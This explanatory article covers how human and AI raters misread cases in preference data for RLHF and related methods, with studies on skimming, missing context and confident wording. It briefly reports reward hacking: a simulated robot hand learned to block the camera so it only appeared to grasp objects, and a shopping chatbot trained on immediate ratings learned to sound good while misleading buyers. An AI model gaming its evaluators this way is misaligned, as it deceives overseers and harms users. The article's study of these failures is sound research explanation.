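# How raters misread the cases they judge in AI preference data

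## What preference labels are and how a misreading enters them

A preference label records that a rater judged one response from an AI model to be better than another. The rater may be a person or another AI model. Companies that build chatbots collect many of these labels because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but picking the better of two answers is fairly easy. Training on the labels makes a model produce more of the kind of response that raters picked.

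This works only if raters judge the case they were given. Sometimes a rater overlooks a sentence, takes a joke for a serious request, or credits a response with something it doesn't contain, and then gives a verdict that would be sensible if that reading were correct. The dataset stores that verdict in the same form as all the others.

### From a judgment to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe its usual form in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers start from a language model that has already learned from examples of good answers. They give it a prompt (in a chat, the whole conversation so far) and sample two responses, and a rater picks one. The dataset stores each comparison as a triple of the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$. The developers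 use many such triples to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Then they adjust the original model, now called the policy, so that its responses score well. A penalty keeps it from straying far from its starting point, since the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

The step from picks to numbers usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for scoring things by paired comparison:

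$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $r$ is a hidden reward that each response is assumed to have. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is one point higher wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is three points higher wins about 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the stored labels as probable as possible.

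According to Raheja and Pochhi (2026) in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, this formula assumes that a single reward function lies behind all the choices, that only differences in reward matter, and that preferences don't form cycles. They note that real preferences sometimes do form cycles and that raters differ from one another. More important for misreadings, the formula treats a label as a noisy reading of one true quantity. The noise shrinks as the gap between the responses grows, so the formula treats the choice of a much worse response as a rare accident. The $x$ is the prompt as stored, and nothing in the formula represents the prompt as the rater understood it.

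Early users of the method knew that raters make mistakes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on human choices between video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which means no choice gets a predicted probability above 95%. That assumption is reasonable for accidental errors, but misreadings can be systematic. If many raters miss the same sentence, their errors can lean the same way and bias the fitted rewards rather than just add noise.

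Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. Given the penalty for straying, each reward function has a best policy that one can write down exactly, and the relation also works backwards. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response equals

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

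where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two responses to one prompt, so the prompt term cancels and the policy can learn from the labels directly. Each triple raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and the push is hardest where the policy's implied rewards rank the pair the other way round. A policy that has the case right therefore gets its hardest push from a label that has it wrong.

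Constitutional feedback replaces the human rater with an AI rater that applies written principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. The AI rater received a conversation, one principle, and two responses marked A and B, and the researchers used the probabilities it assigned to the two letters as the label. They had written 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison; one was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which were used alongside 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The rest of the pipeline stayed as in RLHF. When the AI rater reasoned step by step first, the probabilities usually came out near 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 40 and 60%.

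Anthropic, the company behind the method, has since changed it considerably. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long explanatory document that replaced the old list of principles. Claude uses the constitution to construct several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. An AI rater still has to work out what is happening in a conversation before it can apply any principle.

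### The video game and the king

Suppose a user starts a chat by saying they are playing a video game set at a medieval court, then asks some questions about maps and side quests. Much later, the user asks how to poison the king without anyone seeing. Response A treats this as a question about the game and tells the user to wait until the cupbearer leaves the kitchen, empty the vial into the goblet, and leave by the servants' stairs. Response B declines to help anyone hurt another person.

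A rater who skims the long chat and misses the opening message thinks the user is planning a murder, and so prefers B, the refusal. That would be the right choice if the belief were true, since most people want an assistant to turn away somebody who is planning a murder. But the stored prompt includes the opening message, so the label records a view the rater never held, that in a conversation about a video game, refusing to discuss the plot is better than discussing it.

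A misreading is a false belief about the case that the rater relies on when judging it. The case covers everything the judgment is about, including the user's purpose and what the two responses say, so a rater who knows about the game but thinks that A names a real poison and a dose has also misread it. If telling the rater the missing fact would change the label, the misreading made the difference. It doesn't always make a difference, since a rater who mistakes the user for a novelist still picks A. A label flip, where the label names the worse response as the better one, is a common result of a misreading but is not itself a misreading.

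Many raters could prefer B without misreading anything. One might read every message and think that an assistant shouldn't explain undetected poisonings, even in a game. Someone could dispute this rater's values, but the rater has no facts wrong. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) makes a similar distinction between annotation errors, which come from things like sloppiness or misunderstood instructions, and what it calls human label variation, which is legitimate and worth preserving. Better training and clearer guidelines should reduce the errors. But the careful objector and the rater who skimmed leave identical records. Deleting both labels removes a real view from the data, while keeping both means the mistake is used in training as if it were a value. Xu and colleagues concede that telling errors from legitimate variation remains a practical challenge.

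Attempts to separate rating errors from subjective differences tend to rely on finding contradictions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), for instance, defines an annotation error as a logical inconsistency and treats other differences between raters as subjective. This catches some errors, but it misses a rater who skims two responses and consistently grades the worse one good and the better one bad.

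Inattention is closer to misreading, and often its cause, but it leaves a different mark. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a rater's choice as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta^*$$

Here $\Delta^*$ is the difference in value that the rater would see after full deliberation, $\beta$ is the rater's attention (never below zero, and unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO), and $\eta$ collects defaults such as a habit of picking the first option. When attention falls to zero, the choice no longer depends on the responses' real merits. Xing's main worry is therefore that a comparison can come out near 50–50 either because the responses are about equally good or because a large difference is hard to notice, and fitting a Bradley-Terry model turns both into a small gap in reward. Neither explanation fits the skimmer. Low attention can shrink the effect of $\Delta^*$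 on the choice to nothing, but it can't reverse its direction. The skimmer has compared the responses with some care, but in the wrong case, where the other response really is better, and may choose it quite confidently.

The default term also covers bias towards surface features. A rater may know all about the game and pick B because it is shorter and more neatly laid out. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, lists several such biases, including length, formatting and the opening words of a response. Xing shows that a consistent preference for a format fits Bradley-Terry perfectly, so the model learns it as part of the reward with no sign of a poor fit. Correcting the facts of the case would not change such a rater's choice, because the rater already has them right.

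Some raters have no opinion at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer that someone gives only because the form requires one. In PRISM, a public dataset of human ratings, one person scored the same exchange of hellos 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases where a rater's scores for identical material were at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences that the rater made up on the spot, 4 as measurement failures and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One of the measurement failures closely resembles a misreading. A rater gave a response that merely repeated the user's prompt a 1 on one occasion and a 47 on another, apparently because they hadn't read it properly. The 4 in 44 figure doesn't show how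 common misreadings are, because the method finds only raters who contradict themselves and misses those who misread a response the same way each time.

### Wrong by what standard

The label "B over A" can be wrong only if there is something for it to be wrong about. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three jobs a rater might be doing. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may supply evidence about a fact (is this dosage correct?) or about what a community thinks (would people here find this offensive?). Or they may have authority as a representative sample of the public, a sort of "mini-legislature" whose choices give designers a reason to act even when the designers disagree.

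If raters extend the designers' judgment and the designers would want A, the skimmer's label is plainly wrong. Coyne puts OpenAI's InstructGPT in this class. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained that model with about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The researchers wrote the instructions, settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and stated that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Such designers have no reason to keep a label from a rater who missed the game.

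The same is true if labels are treated as evidence about facts. The skimmer's label is decent evidence that helping a real poisoner is harmful, which nobody doubted, but it has no bearing on the game. If labels are treated as evidence about a community, the effect of the misreading depends on what the designers want to know. The label misleads them if they want to know what people think of response A once they understand the conversation, but it is accurate if they want to know how people react at a glance and many people would miss the opening message. Designers rarely specify which they want, but training a model to serve the user who typed the opening message requires the first.

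The hard case is authority, the view that raters give designers reasons because of who they are, whatever the quality of what they say. On this view, designers can't discard a choice merely because they think it mistaken, just as a law binds even if the legislature passed it on false beliefs. That is a fair argument for letting the skimmer's label stand, but it doesn't quite succeed, because a legislature that is wrong about a bill's effects has still voted on that bill. The skimmer is more like a voter who marks the wrong box on a confusing ballot, having decided whether to help a murderer while the dataset records the answer under a question about a game.

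So the misreading spoils the label here too, but the designers may not substitute their own answer. They would have to point out the game, show the rater the case again, and accept B if the rater still prefers it. Coyne argues that, on the authority view, it is inappropriate to check raters against one another or against the designers' answers. Asking a rater whether the user was playing a game would still be legitimate, because it tests the rater's knowledge of the case without challenging the verdict.

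Labels from an AI rater combine these roles. Coyne reads constitutional feedback as extension in the choice of principles and, at least in part, as evidence in their application. A misreading occurs in the application. The principle may be exactly what the designers intended, but the AI rater applies it to a murder plot that isn't there.

### The robot hand

The best-known early case comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post on the same research as the Atari work. People compared video clips of a simulated robot that was learning to grasp objects. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators wanted a grasp and rewarded the robot because they falsely believed the clips showed one, though their values and attention may have been fine.

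All the evaluators watched from the same camera, so a second or a tenth could easily have agreed with the first. This is a shared misreading, in which most raters of a case make the same mistake and agree on the wrong label. Allowing for random answers doesn't help with it. OpenAI's researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. Unlike in the king example, training had steered the robot hand towards a pose that fooled the evaluators. Nothing had been done to hide the video game, and the message about it was just a long way up the page.

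### Why the error stays out of sight

In a simulation, one can check whether the hand holds the object, but a preference dataset offers little to check a label against, often not even a second opinion. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one of about 40 contractors because of cost, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that several labels per example could have shown where contractors disagree. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) traces this practice to the pipeline's assumption that judgments from different raters and contexts are interchangeable, so that each pair needs only one. The AI-labelled part of *Constitutional AI* also has a single comparison per prompt. According to Xu and colleagues, the major public datasets either rely on one annotator or combine several labels into a consensus. If only one rater noticed that a response was gaming the comparison, the consensus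 label may not record it.

The record also leaves out what the rater believed. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) criticizes Bradley-Terry training for modeling the label without capturing the considerations that produced it. The training has to compensate for the missing information with patterns across similar examples. If raters often skim long chats, those patterns include their misreadings. The strength of a preference also tends to be lost. Lambert describes an eight-point scale that developers reduced to a winner and a loser before training, and adds that "chosen" often means only better than the alternative shown.

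Written reasons would help, and an early Anthropic interface had space for notes. But the reasons people give afterwards are unreliable evidence of what they thought at the time. *Aligning to Illusions* cites experiments by Johansson and colleagues, who secretly replaced the face a subject had chosen with a different one. Subjects noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and gave detailed, confident justifications for choices they had never made.

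Outsiders can do little to make up for this because they see so little of the data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it; the largest recent human datasets released for models are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that after 2022 the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were or how they trained those annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues chose the datasets they studied partly because, in the more widely used ones, the same person almost never sees the same output twice.

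## What raters are not shown

The rater who skimmed the chat about the medieval game could have scrolled up to find the setting. But suppose the rating tool had shown only the last two messages, or the setting had come from a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) that the tool left out. A rater could then read everything on the screen carefully and still prefer the refusal.

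In that position a rater has to guess. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, treat the guess as a step of its own. A user has some purpose and writes a prompt that expresses only part of it. The rater works back from the prompt to a likely purpose and judges the responses by that. Let $\Delta_c$ be how much better one response really is than the other in the true context $c$, let $\hat\Delta$ be the judge's estimate of that gap, and let $\hat c$ be the context the judge has guessed. Then

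$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

This derivation is for reward models, but it holds for any judge. The first term on the right is the error that would remain if the judge knew the context. The second is how far the verdict would move if someone corrected the judge's guess about the context. That second term is near zero if the judge mistakes the gamer for a novelist, but large if the judge mistakes the gamer for a murderer, and rereading doesn't shrink it.

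Whether a wrong guess spoils the label also depends on what information the policy is given. If the stored prompt includes the system prompt and only the rater lacked it, training applies a label made for one case to a different one. Other facts, such as an illness the user never mentions, are missing for both the rater and the policy. The policy can't tailor its answer to those facts, so the label should favor the response that suits the range of people who might send that message. A rater can judge this without knowing who the user is, but misreads the case by settling on one kind of user and forgetting the others.

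### Filling the gaps

The best evidence on missing earlier turns comes from *Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024), in which crowdworkers rated replies from 40 dialogues where one person recommends films to another. The same replies were rated with none, some or all of the preceding conversation visible. Yes-or-no labels for relevance given with no history matched those given with full history 61% of the time. Labels for usefulness, which had three grades, matched 15% of the time. Random picks from three equally common grades would match a third of the time, so the missing turns probably shifted the ratings in one direction rather than just making them noisier. Ratings were higher without the history. If a user asks for something similar to an earlier film and the rater can't see which film, almost any suggestion looks fine.

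Raters who didn't see the history agreed with each other more about usefulness than raters who saw everything. Their Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.64, against 0.56. Raters who lack the same facts can misread a case in the same way, and their shared mistake then looks like consensus. But Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the film seekers themselves, so they couldn't establish which set of labels was right.

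The user's identity and purpose are missing even more often. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to sort 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to compare language models. GPT-4o classed 18% as lacking essential information ("What is the best team in the league?") and 19% as subjective, with some overlap. Three language models agreed that just over half of the queries needed more context. One of the paper's examples is "Is coffee good for you?" A cheerful answer about antioxidants is fine for most people but bad for someone with certain health conditions.

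Some annotation instructions require raters to guess the user's view. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), outside annotators had to assess a dialogue as if they were its user. This is hard when the right answer depends on the user's role and the annotators haven't been told what it is. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that on questions about recovery from opioid addiction, telling a model that the asker was a patient or caregiver made its answers at least 15% more supportive and at least 15% less informative. A rater who doesn't know the asker's role can't tell whether the added support was worth the lost information.

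When a model has read a file or called a tool and the rater can't see the result, the rater has to guess whether the response is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) created this situation in *RLHS*, using a shopping chatbot with a table of product features that shoppers couldn't see. Each shopper had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. For a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5, and the regret rate, measured by whether buyers wanted to return the item, was 64%. The same people rated the same conversation twice, so a change of values can't explain the drop. The drop is probably larger than it would be for an ordinary chatbot, because training on immediate ratings had rewarded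 this one for sounding good.

Raters usually judge a response as soon as it appears, so they almost never see what happens next. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models so rarely ask what a user means. Without the rest of the conversation, a clarifying question looks less complete than a confident answer to the wrong question. They didn't test this on human raters. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested a similar idea on an AI rater. They took real conversations in which a user had complained about a response, and had models revise the response with or without seeing the complaint. The AI rater then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. When only the informed revision had fixed the problem, the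 rater preferred it in 34% of cases for one model's revisions and 54% for another's.

Those two figures are shaky, because another model decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and its verdicts barely agreed with a human check (kappa 0.24). The researchers also planted errors in the responses themselves, where agreement with the human check was much higher (0.81). The rater preferred the fixed version of those responses 55% and 81% of the time. But a planted error is visible in the text, so a sharper rater could have caught it without the user's help. *PersEvalBench* (2026) draws a related distinction for answers that use stored information about a person. A wrong inference about the user often leaves traces in the response, but a rater can't notice that a response has ignored something relevant without seeing the user's history.

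### Same responses, more context

Researchers can find out how much the guesses matter by holding the responses fixed and changing only what the rater knows. Malaviya and colleagues did this for three pairs of models. They used language models to generate the context as follow-up questions with answers ("Do you have hypertension?" "Yes."). The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first and second model in each pair won by majority vote; the rest were ties.

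| Models compared | Human raters, query only | Human raters, with context | AI raters, query only | AI raters, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 39–53 | 54–46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 47–47 | 45–55 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 55–39 | 47–53 |

Given context, the AI raters reversed two clear rankings and turned an even result into a ten-point lead. The human raters reversed no rankings, although Claude's lead over Llama shrank by more than half and ties in that pair rose from 4% to 18%. Win rates show only net change, so they would stay the same if context changed ten labels in one direction and ten in the other. The human raters may therefore have changed many labels or few. With context, agreement rose by 8 to 11 points among AI raters and by 3 to 5 points among humans. The human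 increase wasn't statistically significant, and some of it may be due to the form, which made raters with context first check each response against every stated requirement.

Pitis and colleagues argue that in many comparisons, perhaps most, some further fact could reverse the judgment. For a harsher test, they had GPT-4 Turbo write thousands of pairs where this is certain. In one, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response about vitamins is better if the essay is for a nutrition class, and the one about sales is better if it is for a business competition. Without the context, every model they tested scored about 50%, as the design guarantees. With it, accuracy ranged from 63% to 98%, and a model they had fine-tuned on such pairs scored highest. GPT-4 Turbo reached 90% when the context was a sentence naming the qualities that mattered, but only 75% when the context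 described the user's situation. Human checkers scored at least 95% with both kinds of context.

These pairs show that context can affect judgments, but because of how they were constructed, they can't show how often it does. On Reward Bench, a set of more ordinary comparisons, extra context changed GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 82.4% to 82.1%. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) similarly found that an explanation of the request consistently helped AI raters judge safety on one set of prompts but had no significant effect on another.

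Scores shift most when the user is at risk. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from three leading models to questions about health and money, and had an AI rater score their safety from 1 to 7, with or without a profile of the person asking. For highly vulnerable users, such as someone with low income, heavy debt and little support, adding the profile lowered the scores for the same answers from about 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with few vulnerabilities, the profile made little difference or raised the score slightly. Nobody compared the AI rater's scores with those of human experts, so the direction of the shift is more trustworthy than its size. But the pattern suggests that a rater with no profile scores answers as if the user were fairly comfortable.

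These experiments show that missing context can reverse a preference. None of them took its cases from the labels used to train a major model, so they don't measure how often this has happened in practice.

### The cliff road

A rater can see everything in two recordings and still misjudge the agent that will be trained on the label. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car with two routes to its destination. One runs straight along the edge of a cliff, and the other is longer but stays well away from it. The cliff road is better for a car that can copy the recording exactly and keep driving well afterwards. A rater who imagines such a car will prefer the cliff road, and training on that preference may then send a less capable car over the edge.

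The usual formulas for preferences leave no room for this belief. One assumes that raters add up the rewards in each recording. Another, the regret model, assumes that they compare each action with what a perfect agent would have done. Dandekar and colleagues replace the perfect agent with the one the rater imagines, $\pi_b$:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\Big(\alpha\Big[\sum_{\tau_1}\gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\tau_2}\gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big)$$

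Here $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the recordings, and $A^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is in situation $s$ than the imagined agent's usual behaviour, assuming that agent takes over afterwards. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and $\alpha$ sets how consistently the rater follows the comparison. This is again the Bradley-Terry model, with a reward that includes the rater's belief.

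The ideal belief is about the best policy that training could produce from the given comparisons under any labelling, which may be far from perfect. Suppose a rater's estimate of one action's value in one situation is off by $\delta$. If $J^*$ is the expected return after training on ideal labels and $J_\delta$ the return after training on this rater's labels, then

$$J_\delta \ge J^* - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

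The error does harm only if it makes a worse action look best, and an error of $\delta$ can do that only if the true gap between that action and the best one is at most $\delta$. So the agent loses at most $\delta$ each time it visits the situation. If it were there at every step, it would lose at most $\delta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)$, which is the bound. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is $100\delta$. The proof assumes labels without noise, recordings of a single action, and a policy that follows every label and doesn't generalise between situations. A corollary extends the bound to several errors by setting $\delta$ to the largest. That works if the errors are in different situations, but if a rater overrates one action and underrates the other in the same situation, the two errors can add up.

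The researchers also simulated raters and an agent on a small grid with a cliff, varying how often the agent moved at random. When it never did, labels from raters who believed this led to an average return of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for raters who expected random moves half the time. Correct beliefs also did best when the agent really did move at random half the time. But when it moved at random a tenth of the time, labels from raters who assumed it never did led to a higher return (3.1) than labels from raters who were right (1.5).

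In the human study, people recruited online compared videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of videos. All the driving was legal, but in each pair one video showed faster driving with less room for error and the other showed slower, more cautious driving. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks. The analysis used 46 from each group, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

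People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious driving than people who had seen the good drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the chance that the crash viewer leaned further towards caution would exceed the chance of the reverse by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the controls. The introductory videos were randomly assigned, so they caused the difference, and the crash group also rated the car's skills lower in their comments. But the crash might have changed what people value, by making them more careful about driving in general, and the study doesn't fully separate this from a change in what they believe about this car. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) attempts a similar separation in theory, between people's goals and their mistaken beliefs about how the world responds to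 actions.

Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an agent's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour as training proceeds. The first works only if raters can make sense of the information. The second could make them too cautious early on, because they would be watching an agent with little training when their ratings should reflect what they believe it could do after more.

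### What it costs to show more

The obvious remedy is to show raters whatever the policy is given. The case is strong for system prompts and earlier turns, since the stored prompt already contains them and showing them mostly just adds reading time. A full dialogue in the film study was only about 150 words long, though, and many chats are far longer. As a shortcut, Siro and colleagues showed raters the user's first request for a film instead of the history. Agreement on relevance was 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the full history. But film seekers tend to want one thing throughout, and the researchers found the request by searching for phrases like "looking for" and "recommend me". A search like that could easily miss a message saying that the user is playing a video game. Agreement was lower with summaries written by GPT-4 (0.60), and a summary that left out the game would mislead every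 rater who relied on it.

Showing raters facts about the user raises a privacy problem, but longer prompts don't remove the need for those facts. When Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal details to each question, the gap for highly vulnerable users only narrowed to about one point. They propose that people donate their conversations, but concede that donors wouldn't be representative. Profiles may matter mostly at the start of a conversation. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), evaluators preferred responses written with the user's profile 50% of the time when there was no earlier dialogue, and 40% after four or more turns.

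Invented users avoid the privacy problem, and they do no harm as long as the dataset stores the invented context with the label, so that the policy is given the same case as the rater. What happens after a response can also be simulated. Zhang and colleagues simulated users' replies to clarifying questions and labelled each question by the answer it led to. Compared with standard labels, this raised a score for recovering the answers that different users wanted by 4 to 5 points. Liang and colleagues showed an AI rater simulated outcomes before it judged. Shoppers rated the resulting chatbot 3.69 before learning the facts and 3.71 afterwards. A simulator can be wrong, but if it is never given the chatbot's sales talk, the chatbot can't learn to fool it.

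More context helps only if the rater uses it. Pitis and colleagues told models that they were looking for bad examples and should rate poor responses higher. GPT-4 Turbo still sided with the original preference in 39% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and some smaller models did so in about 70%. A rater may also apply a fact where it isn't relevant. *PairPref* (2026) tested whether models could pick the right reply both when a user's known preference should affect the choice and when it shouldn't. The best model got both right in only 66% of pairs.

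Alternatively, raters could write down what they assumed. Predictions of Chatbot Arena votes give a hint of how much this might explain. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses, the fine-tuned model's accuracy at predicting votes rose only from 77% to 78%. When GPT-4 also saw the vote and inferred a context from it, accuracy reached 91%. However, a context written after the verdict may just restate it, and the face-swapping experiments suggest that people do this sincerely. Asking for the assumption before showing the responses would be safer. This adds writing to every comparison, although Pitis and colleagues found with synthetic users that a profile inferred from 32 labels captured most of the benefit of the true one.

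A "cannot judge" button is easier to add. It would give raters with no basis for a view an alternative to guessing, and it differs from the usual option of declaring a tie, which records that the responses are equally good. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) supports the general point that the design of the rating form matters when an item has several correct ratings. The usual way of validating AI raters selected one that performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings. But the button helps only when raters notice that something is missing, and the film raters who agreed so well without any history might never have pressed it. Developers also have to decide what to do with the comparisons that raters flag. Deleting them would remove many of the cases where the best response is a clarifying question, so it makes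 more sense to find the missing fact and ask again.

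## How human raters read the texts they compare

Even when the whole case is on the screen, a rater has to notice the message about the video game, remember it while reading both responses, and work out what each response tells the user.

Cox (2026), who saw OpenAI's internal instructions, reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that the company's contractors work in three steps. They read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, which can be a whole conversation and sometimes comes with a summary of the user's earlier requests. They summarize what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of responses. The rater's summary could help reviewers catch misreadings, because they would see a mistake such as "wants to poison someone" written there. Public datasets rarely include anything like these summaries, so researchers have had to watch raters work to learn how they read.

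### What raters skip

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduced PreferRead, a dataset in which three people judged each of 1,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of a public Anthropic dataset. The screen blurred all the text except a small patch under the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed what each rater read, in what order and for how long. Psychologists had found that this method picks up much the same patterns as eye tracking, though mostly on texts of a sentence or two. The researchers recruited the 300 raters through Prolific, a site for finding study participants, and paid each $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons.

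The researchers counted a section as re-read if the rater left it for another section and later returned for at least one second. Raters re-read at least one section in 54% of comparisons. They returned to the response they ended up choosing in 38.4% of comparisons, to the rejected response in 25.4%, and to the prompt in 26.1%. When they re-read anything, they finished on the response they chose 74% of the time, apparently as a last check on a decision they had mostly made. The prompt figure matters most for misreadings about the user. Raters never returned to the prompt in almost three-quarters of comparisons, so those who misunderstood the user on the first pass probably didn't correct the mistake.

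Raters also tended to stop reading before the end of a response. They rarely skipped words at the start but skipped more as it went on, especially in the response they rejected. On average they skipped about 22 words of the rejected response and 16 of the chosen one. By a stricter measure, which counts a word only if the pointer rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds, they covered 59% of the prompt and 55% of the responses. Full coverage would be unusual even in normal reading, because people don't dwell on words like "a" and "the".

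Raters who stop reading early can misunderstand what a response says. Stopping can be sensible when, for example, the first paragraph is about the wrong subject, because the last one is unlikely to save the response. But suppose a response to the medieval gamer opens with a warning about violence and then adds that, since this is a game, the player should wait for the cupbearer to leave. A rater who stops after the warning will think the response is a refusal, even if they know all about the game.

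### Which habits go with agreement

PreferRead's raters didn't agree much. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and their choices matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time. Raters who agreed with each other re-read more (p = 0.001), while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more (p = 0.002). The raters who disagreed also moved between sections slightly more often (2.56 moves against 2.42) and read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315). They covered almost the same share of the words (57% against 58%).

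The study doesn't show that developers should make raters look back once and then decide, because nobody assigned raters to re-read or not. A close comparison could easily cause both the back-and-forth and the disagreement. The differences in pace and movement are also small.

A bigger problem with the coverage result is that de Langis and colleagues measured agreement between raters. They take the result as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm label quality, but three raters who all stop before the last paragraph can agree on a label that the last paragraph would have changed. The film raters similarly agreed about usefulness without having seen the conversation.

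Mouse tracking is best at showing what a rater can't have understood. Someone who never uncovered the message about the video game didn't learn about the game from it. But uncovering a message doesn't prove that the rater understood it, as one of PreferRead's own examples illustrates. A user asked for interesting flavorings to mix into beef patties. One response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other digressed into the use of mayonnaise as a weapon. One rater lingered over the line about the weapon and then chose that response. The rater may have found the line funny or misunderstood it, and the pointer's path is consistent with both explanations.

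A few questions about the content would have helped here, and the researchers suggest that task designers ask about the later parts of responses. They also acknowledge that reading through a moving window isn't natural. In a pilot, 20 people commented on the mouse tracking. Seven complained, mainly that it slowed them down, while some others felt it helped them focus. The texts were also short, with an average of 84 words per prompt and 356 words in total per comparison. The researchers left out the longest tenth of the data, where an important message is most likely to be a long way up the page.

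### Confident wording

A rater can read every word of a response and still believe a false claim because it sounds right. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by giving language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. They also used instructions to write in simple or technical language. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error.

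The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. Tone even reversed the comparison between cautious and ordinary responses, with crowdworkers reporting more factual errors in the cautious ones. The researchers found fewer errors there, apparently because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. These results exclude refusals, which the instruction to be cautious raised from 3.5% to 24% of outputs. The researchers proposed the hypothesis and also supplied the reference judgments, which they concede aren't strictly unbiased.

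Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. This correlation is harder to interpret because good answers may sound more confident, so raters being fooled may not explain all of it.

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows how a general impression can distort a specific judgment. The researchers sometimes replaced a response with one that the same model had written for a different request. Raters scored the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, even though neither depends on what the user asked. Their low opinion of the response apparently led them to see faults that weren't there.

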